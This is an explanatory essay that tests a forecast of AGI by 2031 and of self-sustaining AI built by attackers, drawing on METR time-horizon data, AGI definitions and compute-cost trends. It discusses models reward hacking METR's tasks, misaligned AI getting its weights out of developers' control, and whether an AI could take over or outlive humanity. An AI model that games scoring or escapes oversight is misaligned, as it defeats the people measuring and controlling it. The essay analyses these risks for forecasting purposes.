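# AGI within one to five years, and self-sufficient AI built by attackers

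## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Several large companies are trying to build it, and people who follow the field disagree widely about how close they are. The first part of the claim is that AGI could arrive within one to five years if AI keeps improving at its present rate. Counted from December 2026, that means between late 2027 and late 2031. The second part is that attackers, meaning criminals, hostile states or anyone else who wants to do harm with AI, could then train AI systems that keep themselves running without human help.

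The first part of the claim is conditional, so a treaty or voluntary pause that slowed the field would leave it untested rather than refute it. The AI Futures Project, a group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts under a similar condition. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) specifies that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. "Could" is also weaker than "will", so someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2031 at one in five can accept the claim. The word "then" suggests that AGI has to come before the attackers' systems, but it may not have to, since keeping a program running on rented computers takes a narrower set of skills than doing most human jobs.

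### How developers make and run a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It is a neural network, a mathematical structure that uses numbers called weights to turn an input into an output. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) puts the number of weights in the billions or trillions. Developers train the network by running software that repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its score on some task, rather than setting them by hand.

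A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which the network processes an enormous body of text and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss measures how poorly it predicts. For each token, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 when *p* is one half and 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights in a direction that lowers the average loss. A network that predicts all kinds of text well ends up with a great deal of grammar, factual knowledge and programming skill, although no one set out to teach it each of these separately.

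Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a checking program or another model grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make highly graded attempts more likely. The method suits tasks whose answers a computer can check, which is probably one reason models have become so strong at mathematics and code.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Frontier training runs need vast numbers of specialised chips. Running the finished model once takes far less compute, but still requires chips with enough memory to hold the weights. The weights are a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run and copy the model. Some developers keep their weights secret, while others release open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and alter. The usual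 way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further. In the claim about attackers who "train" AI systems, the word could therefore mean either a full training run or fine-tuning somebody else's model, which is far cheaper.

A model by itself only responds to inputs. An agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps. The surrounding software gives it a goal, lets it use tools such as a browser or a command line, feeds the results back to it and repeats the cycle. The model's weights usually stay fixed during the task, so anything the agent learns must be stored in the text it is currently processing or in notes it saves.

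### Definitions of AGI

People use the term AGI loosely, sometimes within a single conversation. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, described an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. She recalled a panel whose moderator had given AGI an extreme definition. The panellists expected that within five years AI would do everything the best human experts can do, and that over the following ten years it would create more jobs than it destroyed. When she pressed some of them on the tension between these forecasts, they retreated to the view that "we kind of already have AGI".

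The best-known definition comes from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, whose charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to tasks, jobs or wages, and OpenAI does not specify which humans the systems must outperform or at what cost. The definition does not exclude physical work. By January 2026 the commentator Dean Ball had judged that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the developer Anthropic, met this definition. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, considers such debates unproductive but disagreed with Ball, noting that Opus 4.5 could not yet do some useful mental work, such as managing a vending machine at a profit. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes a newer OpenAI statement of principles that puts less emphasis on AGI.

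In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of AI experts and practised forecasters when more than half of the panel would agree that a commercially available system met two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must be able to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (judged by 2025 performance) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the survey instead defines the threshold as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This sets a higher standard of human performance but is vaguer about the range of jobs.

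Metaculus, a website where users forecast future events, instead defines AGI by a list of tests. Its easier question, now about "weakly general" AI, first appeared as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It requires a single unified system to pass four tests. The system has to pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with it and try to tell it from a person, at the level of an old competition called the Loebner Silver Prize. It has to score at least 90% on puzzles that ask what an ambiguous word refers to. It has to reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. And it has to learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. "Unified" means that the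 same system could, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem, so a bundle of specialised programs would not count.

The harder Metaculus question concerns "general" AI. According to Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, which reproduces the question, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to identify it as a machine. It must control a robot to assemble a detailed model car, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions. It must average 90% on a broad set of exam-style questions. The fourth criterion, according to a mirror of the question titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*, is 90% accuracy on interview-level programming problems.

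The AI Futures Project has largely given up the word. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces it with a ladder of milestones, each with a test attached:

- An automated coder can replace the whole coding staff of a company building AGI. Using 5% of the company's computing supply and no human coders, it would get as much done as the human coders would without AI.
- A superhuman AI researcher can also take over the rest of AI research. That includes "research taste", the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them, in which it must match a staff made up entirely of researchers as good as the company's best.
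- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once.

When the group does write "AGI" in its charts of past forecasts, it means top-expert-dominating AI.

A hypothetical system illustrates how much these differences matter. Suppose it surpasses every human mathematician and programmer, converses fluently and does well in any written exam, but has no skill with robots and learns poorly on the job. After a month in an office, it knows little more about the place than it did on the first morning. Such a system is plausible because, according to Cotra, agents in early 2026 lagged behind people in learning on the job and flexible long-term memory, even as they surpassed human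 experts on one-shot tasks.

| Definition | Does the system meet it? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Charter wording | Arguable | Whether "most" work means separate tasks or whole jobs |
| Expert panel's AGI | No | A single desk job fails it if over a tenth of the tasks need knowledge built up on the job |
| Weakly general AI | Perhaps | It must learn a video game from under 100 hours of play |
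| General AI | No | The model car |
| Automated coder | Probably | Many fast copies can make up for each one having to reread the code |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Doubtful | Research taste includes learning from experiments |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Probably not | Three months of preparation allow fine-tuning for each job, but the jobs keep changing afterwards |

If such a system appeared in 2028, two people could disagree about whether AGI had arrived and each be right by their own definition, so a date for AGI is of little use without the definition behind it. The definitions also don't form a scale from easy to hard. "Weakly general" AI sounds like the lowest bar, but it includes a learning test that an automated coder might fail. The expert panel's definition doesn't require a robot, yet the panel's median expert puts it at 2050 (if it comes before 2100), while Metaculus users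 in February 2026 expected "general" AI, which must build something with a robot, around 2033.

### Two senses of self-sufficiency

"Keep themselves running without human help" is also ambiguous. In the weaker sense, a self-sustaining AI system pays for its computing, repairs faults in its own software and copies itself to other machines with no human helper, while people still run the power grid and make the chips. In the stronger sense, AI would not need people for anything.

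Cotra's milestone, a completely self-sufficient AI population, belongs to the stronger sense. It means a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots behind them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Just to keep running, the AIs would have to operate robots that maintain and eventually replace the power infrastructure and the buildings around the chips. To multiply, they could at first make their own code more efficient and fit more copies on the same hardware. Once they could gain no more that way, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Over a longer period they would need substitutes for scarce materials, defences against dangers such as geomagnetic storms, and new science.

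She prefers this milestone to AGI partly because phrases like "virtually all cognitive tasks" mean different things to different readers, whereas a world of machines that keeps running after a plague kills every human is easy to picture and hard to redefine as something weaker. It also bears directly on the question she works on, whether AI could take over the world, because an AI that killed every human before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too. And it reveals disagreement, since she suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find her forecast absurd. In January 2026 she thought that a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. The five-year mark falls inside the claim's window, but the ten-year mark, early 2036, comes about four years after it closes.

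Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had earlier proposed a similar test as a definition of AGI. According to Coinlive, he counts an AI as AGI if it could carry on civilisation alone after all humans vanished, given robot bodies. His test covers only the AI's ability, whereas Cotra also requires the robots and factories to be in place already. Under her definition, an AI capable of running a power station does not count if human crews still do the maintenance on the day they die. She accepts this requirement because she expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of being able to.

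The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks Cotra's forecast for self-sufficient AI is far too early, and his own median is 50 years. Much of their dispute in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is about whether robots mainly lack good minds or good bodies. Cotra leans towards minds, which AI progress would supply. Lee answers that no robot hand comes close to a human one, and that a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week makes no economic sense. He also doubts that textbooks contain the knowledge needed to run chip factories. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, he says, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies have strong reasons to train AI on this unwritten knowledge, and that a sufficiently general AI could work things out by trial and error. They disagree less about a halfway stage in which an AI directs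 human workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee accepts that this could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of workers, while Cotra suggests thousands.

In the attacker scenario, a self-sustaining AI system buys or steals computing power that people produce, and performs no step in the chain from quartz mine to power station. If every human died, it would stop soon after the grid failed. Lee's objections about hands, motors and mines therefore don't apply to the weaker sense, and someone who shares his 50-year median can still take the second part of the claim seriously. Likewise, a test in which a model copies itself to another server is no evidence that a self-sufficient population is near.

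### Built by attackers, or escaped from a developer

Cotra herself worries mostly about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a system might seek self-sufficiency without being told to, and she suggests watching for early steps in that direction. The system would have to get its weights, or some other means of running, out of the developer's control while the developer tried to stop it.

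Attackers who build a system to run by itself remove most of those obstacles. They choose the goal, provide the weights and can pay for the first servers, and the system may be doing exactly what they trained it to do. Experiments on whether models try to escape without instructions are therefore relevant mainly to the misaligned case, while experiments on whether a model can copy and maintain itself when instructed are relevant to both. The attackers' case instead raises the question of why people would give up control of a tool they had worked to build. The cases can also merge, since a system that attackers release on purpose may later act in ways they did not intend and can no longer stop.

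## How does extrapolating present trends lead to AGI by 2031?

The simplest argument for AGI by 2031 extends a line on a chart. It has four premises:

- AI capability has grown along a trend that researchers can measure.
- The trend will hold.
- Some level on the measure amounts to AGI.
- The trend reaches that level by late 2031.

The forecast date follows from the chosen growth rate and the capability level that counts as AGI, so the dispute is over those two choices. Ordinary benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) are poorly suited to measuring long trends. Models soon learn to ace each one, and scores on its harder replacement are not comparable, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. In March 2025, METR addressed this problem by placing easy and hard tasks on one scale, based on how long each takes a person. A model's time horizon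 is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people on self-contained computer tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to work as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* reports that METR paid them extra for speed or success, and that they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average less affected by one very slow worker than the ordinary mean. Where METR has no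 reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

METR then gives the tasks to an AI agent, which makes six separate attempts at each, and a program scores the results. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR summarises the decline by fitting a logistic curve, which looks like a stretched S:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *h* and *k* are the values that best fit the agent's results. The chance is one half when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The value of *k* sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives *p* = 0.8, and it is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

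Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. Then *k* is about 0.84, and the curve predicts 64% success on eight-hour tasks and 36% on 32-hour tasks. Its 99% horizon would be about four minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them well would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can run. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Task lengths are based on how long newcomers take, so a two-hour task is one that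 a freelancer or new hire could do in two hours. Somebody who already knows the project might need much less.

### The trend from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
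| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

The values down to GPT-5 come from Time Horizon 1.1, the revised set of 228 tasks that METR introduced in January 2026. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered Opus 4.5's horizon from 5.3 hours to 4.9 hours, the figure that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* read from METR's data file in October. The correction would probably shift the older values a little too. Over the whole table, the horizon grew about 270-fold in three years, which is roughly eight doublings, or one every four and a half months.

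METR's doubling times vary with the period measured. Its January release gave 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also gives four months for the models of 2024 and 2025 together, but three months for those of 2025 alone. Choosing the 89-day figure over the 196-day one assumes that something lasting changed in 2024. The obvious candidate is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer.

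The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate of progress. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when it moved to the new suite, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, making the trend between them steeper. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) had used the old suite and found doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025. It concluded that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than before.

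Results from the first months of 2026 fit the higher rates better. In January, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her own median to 24 hours to allow for a possible speed-up. By March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, though she didn't take the specific number literally (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

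### Extending the line

Using the trend to predict a date for AGI requires choosing a time horizon long enough to count as AGI. Two candidates are a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours). *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, gives a reason for choosing a year. People might be able to divide even very complex problems into pieces that take a year or less, so a model with a year-long horizon might manage any task in its field that a person can do. Success on such tests might not carry over to most human jobs.

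The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the target divided by the starting value. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, a working month is 3.4 doublings away and a working year 7.0. The 80% horizon starts lower, at 3 hours 6 minutes for the same model, so the same targets are 5.8 and 9.3 doublings away. Multiplying by each doubling time gives these dates:

| Doubling time | Working month at 50% | Working year at 50% | Working month at 80% | Working year at 80% |
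|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 | August 2027 | June 2028 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 | February 2028 | April 2029 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 | April 2028 | July 2029 |
| 196 days | January 2028 | December 2029 | April 2029 | March 2031 |

Every date in the table falls before the end of 2031. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds 2.4 doublings, which delays the dates by nine or ten months at the four-month rate and by fifteen or sixteen at the slowest. The starting value matters less. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, and starting there would make the 80% dates one to two and a half months earlier.

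The definition of a year's work makes a larger difference. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* forecasts that models will manage a week's work in 2028, a month's in 2029 and a year's in 2031. Those dates fit a starting point of 12 hours that doubles every seven months, if a year means all 8,760 hours in the calendar. METR measures human working time, so 2,000 hours is the more natural reading, and at 196 days per doubling models would reach that more than a year sooner than 8,760 hours.Combining 8,760 hours with 80% reliability and the slowest rate gives a date in May 2032, just outside the window.

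By December 2026, part of the forecast period has passed. METR was slow to update its public page. When Metavert read it on 6 October, the last logged update was from 8 May, when METR added Mythos Preview. On 20 November METR published a new study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgement.

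An indirect estimate for the autumn models uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines from many benchmarks. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, converted Anthropic's in-house version of this index into task lengths and estimated that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This is presumably a 50% horizon, since Naam's own comparisons imply an 80% horizon of six to nine hours. Starting from 16 hours in March, the horizon would have reached 34 hours by mid-October if it doubled every 196 days, 54 hours if it doubled every four months and 85 hours if it doubled every 89 days. Todd's estimate is therefore closest to the slowest of these trends. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the estimate depends on converting one measure into another and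 the starting value of 16 hours was a lower bound.

AI's time horizon on problems it must answer without first writing out its reasoning has grown faster than the researchers measuring it expected. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on such problems at probably between 15 and 40 minutes, although the model is near the limit of what the test can measure. Based on data up to April 2026, the same researchers' median prediction was that such horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. These horizons aren't comparable with METR's, because METR lets its agents reason at length and use tools.

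### A second measure, and a test for acceleration

The ECI is a useful check because a trend that appears on only one set of tasks could be an accident of those tasks. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts growth since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, nearly twice the earlier rate. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 15 points a year would mean three doublings a year, or one every four months, which agrees with the middle rows of the table.

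The ECI alone isn't enough to estimate a date for AGI. Five more years at 15 points a year would add 75 points, but nobody knows what a model 75 points above today's best could do. Time horizons are at least measured in familiar units, such as a working month. So the index supports the premise that capability has grown along a measurable trend, but estimating when that trend would reach AGI still requires time horizons or a similar measure.

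Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether growth has accelerated using four metrics: the ECI, METR's 50% horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each metric, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. To avoid rewarding curves that fit past data but predict poorly, they fitted each curve to data from early AI models, measured how well it predicted later ones, then added another data point and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly by their error in predictions up to six months ahead.

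Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. On each, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models jumped ahead once and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the statistical analysis could easily have missed a change.

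Epoch AI cautions that the three accelerating metrics are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The evidence for a faster rate is therefore good for the kinds of work METR tests, but much weaker for other work. METR has found exponential trends in other fields too, but with very different time horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

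### Exponential growth or something faster

The dates in the table assume exponential growth, in which each doubling takes as long as the last. If doublings keep getting shorter, growth is superexponential and the dates come earlier. In its original 2025 paper, METR compared several curves and found that an exponential fitted its data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, for the trend over time because it has seen no sign of slowing. A logistic curve looks just like an exponential until it starts to bend, and tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where it will level off.

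Epoch AI's later test narrowly favours a one-time change to a steeper line over continual acceleration. For any one metric, several ever-steepening curves predicted about as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. Growth may have sped up again since then. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's version of the ECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

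The best-known superexponential forecast, in the scenario *AI 2027*, has so far predicted progress months too early. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025, while the scenario's curve reached four hours at the end of that year. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) took this as strong evidence against the curve and doubted that any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon within the year. Mythos Preview came close to eight times GPT-5's horizon in March 2026, on METR's revised tasks.

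### How reliable the measurements are

The recent part of the trend rests on few tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 and relies on estimates for the rest. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks, the data do little to constrain the top of the fitted curve. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings. That is about eleven months of progress if the horizon doubles every 89 days, and more than a year at any of the other rates. Lee (2026) warns in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement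 "extremely noisy".

METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, and the extrapolation starts at 16 hours. If the true value in March 2026 was eight hours instead, every 50% date would be one doubling later, or four months at the middle rate. An error in the slope would shift the dates more because it accumulates over seven doublings.

The 80% horizon gives some reason to doubt the slope. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that Opus 4.6, which jumped ahead on the 50% chart, lies close to a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 on the 80% chart. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve and had previously risen together, so a jump in only one looks partly like noise. One reader thought the 80% horizon had moved little after GPT-4, climbed rapidly as reinforcement learning grew, and returned to its older slope after o3. The post's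 author found this plausible but wanted more data points before calling it a trend.

Models also reward hack, which means they satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, for example by exploiting an error in the program. METR removed or rewrote tasks that were easy to game in this way. It now searches the models' attempts with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious ones before METR decides whether to change the score. Counting a hack as a success makes the horizon too long, but counting it as a failure may make it too short, since the model might have been able to do the task without cheating. There are only 31 long tasks, with six attempts at each, so a handful of these decisions can noticeably change a strong model's result.

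In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of people close to METR, and that the tasks are contrived. If all the times were too long by the same factor, the trend would keep its slope but reach each level later. A factor of three would delay each date by 1.6 doubling times. An error that grew with task length would be worse because it would change the slope. Such an error is possible because METR relies on estimated times for most long tasks.

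A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not add the same difficulty for an AI everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, then climbs almost steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

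The period since 2023 starts with GPT-4, whose horizon was still in the easy stretch, so doubling times that include it could overstate the models' progress. But the horizon kept growing quickly after leaving that stretch, from one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to at least 16 hours with Mythos Preview about 13 months later. That is four doublings, at a little over three months each. Fithian's result weakens the case for inferring a constant growth rate from the early data, but it doesn't show that later growth was slow.

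### Three ways the argument can turn out

*METR Time Horizons* condenses the issue into a choice. At least one of these statements, its author argues, has to be true:

- AI could saturate METR's and Epoch's benchmarks without reaching AGI.
- The recent pace, which the post puts at one doubling every three and a half months, is temporary and slows down significantly in 2026 or 2027.
- AGI is on course for the late 2020s.

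The choice is useful because a sceptic has to say which premise fails. More than one of the statements can be true. For example, someone who expects a slowdown may also think the benchmarks are too narrow.

Some evidence already suggests that models can exhaust the benchmarks without reaching AGI. The two highest ECI scores belong to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which launched on 17 November 2026 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). But when Hong gave them and four other models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, none met the standard of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

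AI performance on real work is also rising, but from a lower level. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of its agents on in-house research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes on such tasks, 33 times shorter than the benchmarks would suggest. If both horizons double every four months, the real-world one lags by about five doublings, or 20 months, but Naam argues that it is growing much more slowly.

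The post's author expects the pace to slow but still gives a median of about three years to AGI. In the slowdown scenario, models' horizons double more slowly during 2026 and return to doubling every seven months in 2027. Two years at the faster pace would still have made those horizons about ten times longer than the old trend predicted, putting models roughly two years ahead of it.

Even if progress slowed to its 2019–2025 rate, the extrapolated dates would still fall by the end of 2031. The 50% horizon would be shorter than a working year in December 2031 only if doublings took ten months or more on average from March 2026, considerably slower than that rate. The margin is thin at 80% reliability, where an average of seven and a half months would leave the horizon short of a working year.

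## What keeps progress going, and what could slow it before 2031?

The extrapolated dates hold only if the factors that have been improving AI continue to improve it. In 2025 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours argued from those factors that AGI, roughly meaning AI at least as good as people at most cognitive tasks, could well arrive by about 2030. He put the chance of AI with transformative effects by then at about 50%, but said his estimate moved between 30% and 80% depending on the day.

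### Todd's argument

Todd credited recent progress to four drivers:

- **Pretraining.** Each tenfold increase in training compute had brought a steady gain across many tests.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A model that solves harder problems also produces correct worked solutions, which developers can use to train the next model.
- **More computation per answer.** OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, kept gaining accuracy on coding problems as it thought up to 100 times longer.
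- **Agent scaffolding.** This is the software around the model. Small gains in reliability matter a great deal here, because an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 20 steps in a row only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time.

All four depend on growing supplies of computing power and researchers, and neither can keep growing at its recent rate for long. Todd thought large technology companies could afford training runs of about $10 billion in 2028. Another tenfold increase would require hundreds of billions in investment, and the next would require trillions, which would make sense only if AI was already earning trillions. Growth in the research workforce is also hard to sustain. OpenAI went from about 300 employees to 3,000 in four years, and each discovery tends to make the next one harder to find.

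Todd therefore expected growth in these inputs to slow between 2028 and 2032. AGI is most likely to arrive while the inputs are growing fastest, so if it hasn't arrived before the slowdown, it becomes less likely in any later year. He allowed for mixed outcomes, such as growth slowing gradually and AGI arriving in the early 2030s.

### What has held since 2025

Todd's extrapolation was too cautious about the near term. He projected that by the end of 2026 models would manage tasks that take people six hours, but in March METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of 16 hours or more. Reinforcement learning has worked as he expected, at least in programming and mathematics. He called agents the least certain driver of progress, and they still are, since none of the six models in Hong's test met the standard of an employee.

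*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code they had not trained on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

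GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees little further gain between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then a leap (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). A model that scored about 0.76, or 47% on the same assumption, later produced OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics.

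On this measure, Todd's first driver stalled at OpenAI for about three years, yet time horizons kept doubling. This is good evidence for his view that progress has several sources, so one can falter without stopping the rest. The recent leap is less certain. It covers less than a year of models, and outsiders can't check the result because the test data come from OpenAI's own codebase. Mowshowitz also relays a worry from Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, that the bend in the curve is an artefact of the measurement. This could happen, for example, if newer models trained on more code that resembles the test.

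### Compute and the money to buy it

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Part of that growth comes from better chips, which Todd estimated improve by about 35% a year. If computing power per dollar improves at the same rate, spending has to rise about 3.7-fold a year (5/1.35) to sustain that growth.

Todd estimated that a run with 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute, which he expected around 2028, would cost about $6 billion. The cluster of chips to carry it out would cost about $60 billion, since a single run uses up only a small part of the chips' working life. Continuing from there at 5x a year gives these figures:

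| Year | Compute relative to GPT-4 | Cost of the run | Cost of the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1,000 times | $6 billion | $60 billion |
| 2029 | 5,000 times | $22 billion | $220 billion |
| 2030 | 25,000 times | $82 billion | $820 billion |
| 2031 | 125,000 times | $300 billion | $3 trillion |

Stargate, the data-centre programme that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, has a planned budget of $500 billion. If all of it went into one cluster, it would cover growth by a factor of 8.3 from the 2028 level. At 3.7-fold growth a year, that would take 1.6 years (log 8.3 / log 3.7), so the money would run out in 2029 or early 2030. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest stock-market flotation on record. That would pay for the 2028 cluster and about twelve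 more weeks of growth.

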